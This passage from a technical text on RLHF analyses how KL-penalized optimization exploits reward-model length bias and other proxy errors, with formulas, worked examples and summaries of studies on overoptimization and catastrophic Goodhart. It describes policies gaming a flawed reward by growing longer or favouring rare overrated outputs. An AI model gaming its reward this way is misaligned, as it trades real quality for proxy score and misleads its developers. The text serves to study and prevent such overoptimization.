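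A developer therefore needs two slopes. Suppose the score rises by 0.0081 per token in a sweep that varies length at fixed content, and by 0.012 per token across sampled responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.1 the policy should become 75 tokens longer. About 51 of those tokens come from the reward for length itself, and the other 24 accompany content that the reward model values. A developer with only the slope from the sweep would underestimate the growth, and with only the slope from the samples would attribute all of it to the bias.

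### A slope that changes with length

The score-length curves fitted for FiMi-RM flattened towards their upper end, so a constant slope may be wrong even over moderate distances. Adding a squared term to the reward keeps the calculation exact. Let b be the slope at the reference mean and g the amount by which the slope changes with each token. Then

```
change in mean length = (s²b/β) / (1 − g·s²/β)
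```

If the slope falls to zero at 200 tokens, g is −0.000081, and the mean in the worked example reaches 134 tokens at β = 0.1 instead of 151. At β = 0.02 it reaches 172 instead of 353. However small β becomes, the mean never passes 200 tokens, where the score peaks.

If the slope instead doubles by 200 tokens, the mean at β = 0.1 reaches 203. The formula also requires β to be greater than g·s², which is 0.051 here. Below that value, the reward for length grows faster than the penalty, and no finite length is best. Lamparth and colleagues give the same condition for a feature with a standard deviation of one. An ordinary length sweep is enough to estimate g, but only over the lengths it includes.

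### Longer tails and a threshold in β

With a normal distribution of length, each extra token increases the KL penalty by more than the one before, so a constant reward slope produces a finite shift in length for every β. Other distributions of length do not have this property.

Suppose the reference policy ends its response with probability 0.02 after each token. Its responses then average 50 tokens, and it continues with probability 0.98 each time. A policy that simply kept writing would add −ln 0.98, or 0.0202 nats, for each token. The penalty charges 0.0202β for that token, at any length, while the reward model pays 0.0081. If the charge is smaller than the payment, every further token is worth writing and there is no best length. A finite optimum therefore requires

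```
β > b / (−ln 0.98) = 0.0081 / 0.0202 ≈ 0.40
```

The same condition follows from the normalizing constant Z, which sums the reference probability times exp(bL/β) over all lengths L. Each term is 0.98·exp(b/β) times the previous one, so the sum is finite only if that factor is below one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the general requirement that the tilted policy is well defined only when Z is finite.

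Above the threshold, the optimal policy also stops with a constant probability at each token, but a lower one:

| β | Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length | KL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 2.00% | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20% | 83 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.67% | 150 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 250 | 2.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.22% | 454 | 6.0 |
| 0.42 | 0.09% | 1,091 | 18 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.42 more than quadruples the mean length. In the normal example, the same change would add less than two tokens. A developer who lowered β in small steps with a reference policy like this one might see length grow modestly for several runs and then increase very sharply in the next.

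Below the threshold, only the developer's cap on generation limits length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens and β = 0.1, the optimal policy averages 996 tokens and has a KL divergence of about 20 nats. About three quarters of its responses reach the cap. The threshold depends on how quickly long responses become rare. A policy that stops with probability 0.01 at each token averages 100 tokens, as in the normal example, and has a threshold of about 0.81.

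A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of length is normal, has an even longer tail. It is heavy-tailed in the sense used in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Z is then infinite for every positive β, so there is no finite optimum without a cap. Kwa and colleagues prove more general results about KL penalties and heavy-tailed reward. They also point out that a model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many sequences, so no real distribution of this kind is strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether a heavy-tailed curve fits the lengths up to the cap.

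The difference appears even when the two distributions look alike near the middle. Suppose the lengths are log-normal, with the same mean of 100 tokens and standard deviation of 25. Each extra token then lowers a response's log-probability under the reference policy by at most 0.066 nats, a maximum reached at around 250 tokens. At β = 0.1, the reward for each token offsets a drop of 0.081 nats, which is more than the drop at any length. The optimum is therefore at the cap, whereas with normal lengths the optimized policy had a mean of 151 tokens.

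At β = 0.2, the reward for an extra token offsets only 0.041 nats of KL divergence. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the optimal policy averages about 146 tokens. With a cap of 4,000, almost all of its responses reach the cap, because beyond about 960 tokens each extra token again adds more reward than KL penalty, and the higher cap leaves enough room to make up the earlier loss. Online training may not find this optimum, because a policy writing around 146 tokens would almost never produce a response of several thousand. At β = 0.1 there is no such barrier, since every small increase in length adds more reward than penalty.

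A developer can get some idea of the tail by sampling many responses to one prompt and plotting the logarithm of the share longer than L against L. If lengths are normally distributed, the curve falls more and more steeply. If the chance of stopping is the same at every token, the plot is a straight line, and the threshold value of β is b divided by the line's rate of fall per token. If lengths are log-normal, the curve eventually becomes flatter. However, a thousand responses contain very little information about events rarer than one in a thousand, and in the normal example a length of 201 tokens is already rarer than one in 30,000.

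### Comparison with best-of-16

Best-of-n sampling from the reference policy also favours long responses, but it does not change the model's probabilities. To find its KL divergence, let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given one. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ in u, compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives

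```
KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

For n = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is 1.8 nats, assuming no ties. If the score depends only on length, the longest of 16 draws from the normal example averages about 144 tokens, which is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A KL-penalized policy with the same divergence would average 148, so the two methods are almost equally efficient here. About 31% of the selected responses exceed 150 tokens, but hardly any exceed 200. Best-of-n would need more than 20,000 draws per response to average 201 tokens, as the penalized policy does at β = 0.05.

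Best-of-n and KL-penalized optimization respond differently when the tail of the length distribution changes. The KL of best-of-16 stays at 1.8 nats for any distribution without ties, and its average length changes only moderately, from about 151 tokens for the log-normal example to 168 for the policy that stops with probability 0.02 at each token. At β = 0.1, a penalized policy would reach the length cap in both cases. Best-of-n can return only responses sampled from the reference policy, so it returns a very long response about as rarely as one appears among the n samples.

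The rest of the score also affects length differently under best-of-n than under the KL-penalized policy. If the score depends only on length, best-of-n selects the same response with a slope of 0.0081 as with one a hundred times smaller. If other properties add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, length has less influence on each choice, and the average selected response in the normal example falls from 144 tokens to 117. The same variation raises the penalized policy's KL divergence, but its mean length stays at 151 tokens for β = 0.1. A best-of-16 test that shows little growth in length is therefore weak evidence about how training will change length.

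### Several biased features

A reward model may be biased towards other features as well. If they are independent and normal under the reference policy, and the score is linear in each, the optimal policy moves each one as if the others were absent. Their KL divergences add up. Feature i contributes sᵢ²bᵢ²/(2β²), so its share of the total is

```
(bᵢ·sᵢ)² / sum over all features of (bⱼ·sⱼ)²
```

β cancels. A smaller β moves the policy further along every feature but does not change how the features divide the KL between them. The invented example below adds two features, each rated on a seven-point scale, with β = 0.1:

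| Feature | Slope | Standard deviation | Change in mean | KL in nats | Share of KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.0081 per token | 25 tokens | 51 tokens | 2.05 | 55.8% |
| Expressed confidence | 0.15 per point | 1 point | 1.5 points | 1.13 | 30.6% |
| Agreement with the user | 0.10 per point | 1 point | 1.0 point | 0.50 | 13.6% |

Features measured in different units can be compared by slope times standard deviation, which is the change in score when a feature moves by one standard deviation. The KL depends on the square of this product, so a feature with twice the value of another contributes four times as much to the KL. A feature with a steep slope will still move little if it hardly varies in the reference policy's responses. For bounded ratings, the formula must fail at some point. At β = 0.02, it gives a shift of 7.5 points in expressed confidence, which is more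 than a seven-point scale allows.

The effect of removing the reward for length depends on how the run controls its KL. At a fixed β of 0.1, the other two features move exactly as far as before, and the total KL falls from 3.7 nats to 1.6. Many runs instead adjust β to keep the KL near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. If the target stays at 3.7 nats, β falls to about 0.067, and the other two features move 1.5 times as far. Correcting the length bias then increases the other biases, even though they are unrelated to length.

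Real features are seldom independent. Lamparth and colleagues point out that counts such as exclamation marks, bullet points and headers are tied to length, because a short response has little room for them. For correlated normal features, they show that the change in the vector of means is Σc/β, where Σ is the reference policy's covariance matrix and c lists the slopes. In the case of length and list items this becomes

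```
change in mean length = ( s²b + cov(length, items) · b_items ) / β
```

Suppose the number of list items has a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.5 with length, and a reward slope of 0.05 per item. At β = 0.1, the reward for list items would make responses 12.5 tokens longer even if the reward model gave nothing for length. With both slopes included, length grows by 63 tokens and the KL is 3.6 nats. About 1.0 nat of that comes from a term containing both slopes, so the KL can't be divided exactly between the two features.

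### A reward that predicts well but lowers acceptance

So far the harm has come from moving a whole distribution beyond the annotated range. A single rare response with a slightly higher score can also be enough. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of this, which he calls a two-point example although it has three possible completions. Each completion has a true acceptability, the probability that it is acceptable, and a score on a spurious feature. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score:

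| Completion | Probability under the reference policy | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the reference policy's outputs, the reward predicts acceptability well. It ranks the two common completions correctly, and the correlation is 0.88. But completion 3, the worst one, has the highest reward. Gans shows that as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on completion 3, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

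The optimum formula also gives the policy at values of β between these end points. As β decreases, acceptability first rises, to about 0.86 at a β of 0.035, because the policy moves from completion 2 to completion 1. Completion 3 scores only 0.02 more than completion 1, so β must be much smaller before completion 3 overcomes its low starting probability. When β reaches about 0.008, acceptability has fallen back to 0.743, completion 3 makes up 31% of outputs, and the KL divergence is only 1.1 nats. Very long responses can act like completion 3 when the reward model overrates length, since they are rare under the reference policy but have the highest scores.

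The correlation of 0.88 gives little protection because it weights each completion by its probability under the reference policy. Those weights are appropriate at the start of training, when a small amount of optimization changes average acceptability in proportion to the covariance between acceptability and reward. Later, the relevant weights are the trained policy's own probabilities, which give completion 3 far more weight than the reference policy does.

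Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the scoring error can be made as small as one likes on the reference policy's samples. Good outputs have a true reward and a score of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but they score γ, a positive number, and the reference policy produces them with total probability ε. The average squared error of the score is ε(1 + γ)², while the optimal policy produces bad outputs with probability

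```
ε·exp(γ/β) / ( 1 − ε + ε·exp(γ/β) )
```

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.5, the average squared error is about 0.002. A developer who checked 100 samples from the reference policy would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad output. After optimization, bad outputs make up 13% of responses at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05.

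## Setting the KL budget, and what it cannot contain

In the worked example, the same reward model lengthened responses by 25 tokens at β = 0.2 and by 253 at β = 0.02. A developer therefore has to decide how much KL divergence to allow and know which errors a KL limit does not prevent.

### Fixed β, a target KL or early stopping

The simplest method is to fix β and accept the resulting KL divergence, which changes with the scale of the reward model's scores. In the worked example, a retrained reward model with twice the slope would quadruple the KL.

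Another method is to adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target. The scale of the scores then no longer matters, but the training program keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target, even if further optimization brings no real improvement. If length alone determined the score, a target of 2 nats would add 50 tokens in the worked example, whether the slope was 0.0081 or a tenth of that.

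With early stopping, the developer trains with a small penalty or none, saves the policy at regular intervals and keeps the version whose responses people judge best. This takes more human labour than the other methods, but it uses evidence about true quality.

All of these methods estimate the KL by averaging the log ratio over sampled responses. This average can be small even when the policy has moved far on some prompts. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 tokens on 90% of prompts and 40 on the rest, and the slope is the same on every prompt. When the average KL is 1 nat, it is 6.4 nats on the more variable prompts and 0.4 nats on the others.

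### How true reward changes as KL grows

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of true reward against KL. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized policies against the proxies, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score as the true reward. Most of the PPO runs used no KL penalty.

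The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, two curves fit the gain in gold reward:

```
best-of-n:               gain = d · (a − q·d)
reinforcement learning:  gain = d · (a − q·ln d)
```

The coefficient a describes the initial rise, and q describes the loss that eventually outweighs it. Each method has its own values of a and q. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

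Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2q) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/q − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A developer could in principle fit a and q early in a reinforcement learning run and predict the peak, but the exponential makes the prediction sensitive to small measurement errors. If the true reward has risen by 0.50 at 1 nat and by 0.80 at 4 nats, the formula puts the peak at 139 nats. If the second measurement is 0.75 instead, the peak moves to 35 nats.

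Larger reward models had a smaller *q*, while *a* for reinforcement learning hardly depended on their size. Gao and colleagues attribute most of *q* to failures outside the reward model's training distribution, so they interpret the smaller *q* as greater robustness. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More comparisons helped after that, but the gains didn't follow a simple formula. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL.

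The right budget depends on the optimization method. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. A limit found with best-of-n therefore can't be applied directly to PPO. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run would about quadruple the KL.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was equivalent to stopping early. A developer comparing runs at equal KL could therefore mistake the penalized run's higher proxy reward for an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training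 settings.

They also estimate what happens if developers collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model each time. If a and q stay the same and the distances d add up across k rounds, the final gold reward is higher by q·d·ln k. For length, new labels would help most if annotators judged the longer responses that the current policy writes, because that would extend the annotated range.

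These experiments can't reveal an error that the gold and proxy reward models share. If the gold model also overrated long answers, extra length would raise the score used as true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want.

### How much KL a set of comparisons supports

Aouad and colleagues ask how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward from a KL budget K and M comparisons, here in standard deviations of true reward:

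```
gain ≤ √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

In the model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and p is the probability that a response suits a given prompt. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards.

The limit from K follows from a general inequality between KL and averages. For any positive t, the inequality caps the gain at K/t + t/2, and t = √(2K) gives the lowest cap, √(2K). The limit from M follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best labelled one. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows like √(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when K and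 M are large.

They conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 nats to the budget. The absolute level is harder to determine because p is stylized. With 300,000 comparisons, the expression in the formula gives 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt and 6.4 if one in a thousand does. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

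Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They labeled these with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets of increasing size, starting at 600 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they applied best-of-n and approximated the KL-penalized optimum by reweighting the sampled responses.

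The highest gold reward reached at each M was nearly linear in √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all reported combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. But a linear fit in ln M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore better for strongly diminishing returns than for the square root. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly.

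The theory also treats each response's reward as independent of every other's, which is a larger problem for length because it leaves no shared feature along which a proxy could extrapolate. The proof's proxy gives every unlabelled response the average reward, whereas a reward model that extrapolates its slope with length gives an unlabelled 600-token response a very high reward. With the proof's proxy, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward for every policy, so the gain can level off but can never fall.

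Under this rule, more comparisons inside the old range could even make the problem worse. A hundred times as many would add 4.6 nats to the budget. In the worked example, raising the budget from 2 to 6.6 nats moves the mean length from 150 to 191 tokens, even if every new comparison involves only responses shorter than 150 tokens. The experiments do not test this case either, because best-of-n and reweighting can only select responses the reference policy has already generated. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work.

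### Improbable responses and unjudged responses

A response can be improbable under the reference policy and still lie well inside the annotated range. It can also be fairly common under the reference policy and lie outside the range. In this invented example, the annotated range ends at 150 tokens, and the reference policy writes more than 300 tokens in 1% of its responses:

| Change in the policy | KL in nats | Position of the favoured responses |
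| --- | --- | --- |
| Always writes one particular 100-token answer with a reference probability of e⁻⁸⁰ | 80 | Inside the range |
| Writes more than 300 tokens every time | 4.6 | Outside the range |
| Writes more than 300 tokens 10% of the time | 0.14 | Outside the range |

The last two rows assume that the policy otherwise keeps the reference policy's probabilities in proportion. A budget of 5 nats would rule out the first policy, whose answer annotators could easily have judged, and allow the other two. Gao and colleagues similarly note that, in general, some changes raise KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget.

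The reference policy's response lengths differ most from those annotators judged when the comparisons come from a different source than the reference policy, or when the developer filters them by length. A histogram of the reference policy's lengths, laid over the annotated range, shows how much probability lies outside that range before training starts.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

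Kwa and colleagues prove that even a tiny KL budget allows an unlimited rise in proxy reward if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, like the log-normal lengths in the earlier example, rather than light-tailed, like the normal ones.

If the scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL, however small, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays below that KL. The proof takes the responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of them scores at least t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL is about

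```
(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(score > t) )
```

For a heavy-tailed distribution, −ln P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. With c = 1, the calculation gives these values for three distributions:

| Distribution of scores | Rise in average score | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, P(score > t) = 1/t³ | about 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
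| Exponential, P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ | about 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | about 1 | 500 | 500,000 |

A larger c raises the average further, and with the power law a high enough threshold still brings the KL close to zero. With light-tailed scores, a limit on KL also limits the average score. The difference matters most when the true reward is light-tailed and the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. A policy with almost no KL can then have an enormous proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

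The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues still think a target KL would be vulnerable. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further at the same KL by making its rare, overrated responses more extreme and giving up quality in the others.

They also prove that if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V, and its error is light-tailed. Yet almost all the responses with the most extreme proxy scores have a middling true reward and a large error,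 so selecting them brings the average true reward back to zero.

Extrapolation along length breaks the independence assumption in the same way, because length affects both the error and the true reward. In the worked example, the error is zero up to 150 tokens and grows by 0.0162 per token after that. The error is light-tailed when lengths are normally distributed, but the true reward still fell at small values of β. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

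"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise the average score much at a low KL. A policy that wrote the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score.

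On this evidence, catastrophic Goodhart looks unlikely for these two models. The evidence is much weaker for long answers, because the Llama responses and the sequences in the search had at most 133 tokens. The random sequences had 1,024 tokens, but they are little evidence of how Starling scores long, fluent text.

### Chi-squared regularization

One alternative to the KL penalty is to penalize the chi-squared divergence. Let w be the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. The KL is the average of ln w over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence is the average of w, minus one. If every response the policy writes is 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference policy, the KL is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. The chi-squared penalty therefore rises much faster when a policy concentrates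 on responses that were rare under the reference policy.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal w grows exponentially with the score. Under a chi-squared penalty it grows linearly, and responses below some cut-off get probability zero:

```
w = max( 0, (r − c) / λ )
```

Here λ is the coefficient of half the chi-squared divergence, and c is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. For small changes, half the chi-squared divergence is nearly equal to the KL, so the two coefficients are comparable. In the worked example with normal lengths, they give these means:

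| Coefficient | Mean length with a KL penalty | Mean length with a chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 125 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 151 | 129 |
| 0.05 | 201 | 137 |
| 0.02 | 353 | 146 |

The chi-squared penalty also avoids the threshold that appears when the reference policy stops with probability 0.02 at each token. With a coefficient of 0.1, the KL-penalized policy in that example runs to the length cap, while the chi-squared one averages about 168 tokens. But neither divergence depends on what annotators judged, and in the last row of the table about a third of responses still exceed 150 tokens.

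*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines the two penalties in one objective and derives a DPO-style method, χPO, from it. Its guarantee against overoptimization relies on pessimism, which means allowing for possible errors in the reward model where data are scarce. The proof also uses the learned reward's accuracy on the reference policy's distribution.

A simple inequality explains why the chi-squared divergence is suited to this purpose. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a sharp version of it for robots that plan with a reward learned from human preferences. Let e be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the reference distribution. Then

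```
| gain in proxy reward − gain in true reward | ≤ e · √(chi-squared divergence)
```

The example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, in which the reward model overrates one output in a thousand, reaches this limit exactly. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.047 and the chi-squared divergence is 16.5, so the limit is 0.19. The proxy reward rises by 0.06 and the true reward falls by 0.13, at a KL of only 0.51 nats.

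Bakshi and Bose also derive a stopping rule. The best guarantee comes from a chi-squared penalty whose coefficient times the square root of the divergence equals the standard deviation of the error. If that standard deviation is at least as large as that of the scores, no policy can guarantee an improvement. In their experiments, searching harder for high-scoring plans cut true performance by up to 76%, although accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 75% and 97%. On two tasks, the planner with the rule, calibrated on 100 ranked pairs, kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's performance. The rule prevented most of the damage but did not improve on the starting policy.

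For language models, the error is hard to estimate because a small sample would usually miss the one-in-a-thousand error above. Bakshi and Bose add that the rule can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who calibrates it. If both favour longer answers, their ratings will agree on the responses the reward model overrates.

### Penalizing only uncertain samples

A uniform KL penalty also discourages changes that the reward model scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by applying the penalty only where the reward model looks unreliable. The paper studies image generators, where an optimized model can score well on a narrow test while its pictures get worse.

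For each image, the method calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share under two other reward models. A large difference means that the proxy ranks the image much higher than the other two models do on average, and the KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences. The method also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. Finally, it increases the training signal for good images that differ from the rest of their group.

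One experiment rewarded legible text in images, and another rewarded following instructions about objects, such as their number and position. HPSv3, a separate model of human preference that played no part in training, provided a check:

| Training | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
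| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached almost the same proxy reward as training without a penalty, and its HPSv3 score fell much less. The uniform penalty preserved the HPSv3 score better than GARDO in both experiments but reached a lower proxy reward. The run without the diversity part still uses both selective penalties and reference updates, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

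The method might not transfer well to length bias. It depends on disagreement between reward models, and several language reward models trained on similar comparisons could all continue the same slope beyond 150 tokens. Their scores for a 600-token response would then agree, and the penalty would not apply. A developer could instead base the penalty on length, but He and colleagues do not test this.

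Updating the reference policy risks letting the trained policy drift further than the monitored KL indicates. In the worked example, a single budget of 10 nats moves the mean length from 100 to 212 tokens. Five budgets of 2 nats, each measured from an updated reference policy, move it to 350. The monitored KL never exceeds 2 nats, but the KL from the original reference policy reaches 50.

### KL terms in current training recipes

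Published training recipes vary mainly with the source of the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes one in its GRPO objective, with prompts ranging from coding and mathematics to writing and role-play.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, removes the KL penalty because the policy diverges substantially under GRPO anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

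A rule can often check mathematical answers, so the reward does not depend on the range of responses annotators judged. Success without a KL term in that setting is therefore weak evidence that the term is unnecessary for a reward learned from comparisons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two further reasoning projects from 2025 that trained without the penalty, at least one of them with rule-based rewards. For learned rewards, it calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximizes the same faulty proxy within a smaller region.

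Even in reasoning tasks, a KL penalty does not reliably prevent performance from declining late in training. *ARMOR* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, in a phase of training where overoptimization appears. Under the usual penalties, the policy concentrated on a few ways of reasoning and dropped others that generalized, and its performance fell. A very strong penalty (β = 1.0) limited both useful and harmful changes.

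The way a recipe averages the KL penalty can also affect response length. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages it over the tokens of each response, so a total divergence of 8 nats counts as 0.08 on a 100-token response but 0.02 on a 400-token one. Because the policy can reduce the penalty by spreading the same divergence over a longer response, the developer should also record the total divergence per response.

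## Watching for length growth in PPO and other online training

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, but it does not show whether the responses have left the range annotators judged, so the developer has to check the responses during the run.

### How each round lengthens the next

In online training, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, so each update to the policy changes the next batch of responses to be scored. If longer responses score higher, the responses in that batch will be longer on average.

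In the worked example, the reference policy's responses average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 25, and annotators judged responses of up to 150 tokens. About 11 of the first 500 responses exceed 150 tokens, so from the start the reward model scores some responses longer than any the annotators judged. Initially, a 120-token response scores 0.16 more than the average one, so training makes it more probable, but once the average has grown to 168 tokens, the same response scores 0.39 less than average and training makes it less probable. A response only has to be somewhat longer than the current average to be reinforced, so the policy can reach lengths that the reference policy would almost never produce.

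A simplified round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × net reward) and rescales. Here η is a step size, and the net reward is the score minus the KL penalty for that response. With normally distributed lengths,

```
new mean = old mean + η · ( s²b − β · (old mean − reference mean) )
```

The reward adds the same amount in every round, while the pull of the KL penalty grows with distance. The two balance at the end point of the drift formula, which is 201 tokens at β = 0.05. With η = 4, each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance:

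| Round | Mean length | Responses over 150 tokens | KL in nats | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 12% | 0.3 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 149 | 49% | 2.0 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 168 | 77% | 3.7 | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| 10 | 190 | 95% | 6.5 | +0.73 | +0.07 |

The true reward peaks around round 3, when half the responses lie outside the range. The proxy reward keeps rising.

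GRPO can increase length more than this. It subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If length and score are jointly normal and the KL penalty covers the whole response, the change in mean length at the optimum becomes ρ·s/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and score within a prompt. If length alone determines the score, ρ is 1, and responses grow by 250 tokens at β = 0.1 however small the slope b is, compared with 51 tokens without the division.

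### How much of the reward gain came from length

Early papers on preference optimization noted that outputs grew longer but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward depended on the added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses to each conversation and was prompted to make one of them worse, for example with an instruction to be unhelpful.

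To separate length from other changes, they sorted responses into 20-token bins and compared average scores before and after PPO within each bin. An invented example with wider bins shows the calculation:

| Length | Share before | Score before | Share after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80–119 tokens | 60% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.05 |
| 120–159 | 35% | 1.40 | 40% | 1.45 |
| 160–199 | 5% | 1.80 | 50% | 1.85 |

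The average score rises from 1.18 to 1.61, a gain of 0.43. But within every bin it rises by only 0.05, so 12% of the gain would remain if lengths had not changed. The rest comes from the move into longer bins. Singhal and colleagues call the part within bins the non-length reward gain:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length of labelled responses | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
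| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within bins, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share of reward gain within bins, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Response lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped on WebGPT and Stack at the smaller β, so those estimates used few shared length bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a larger β. On Stack, the responses were already close to the length limit before training, which left little room for gains from length.

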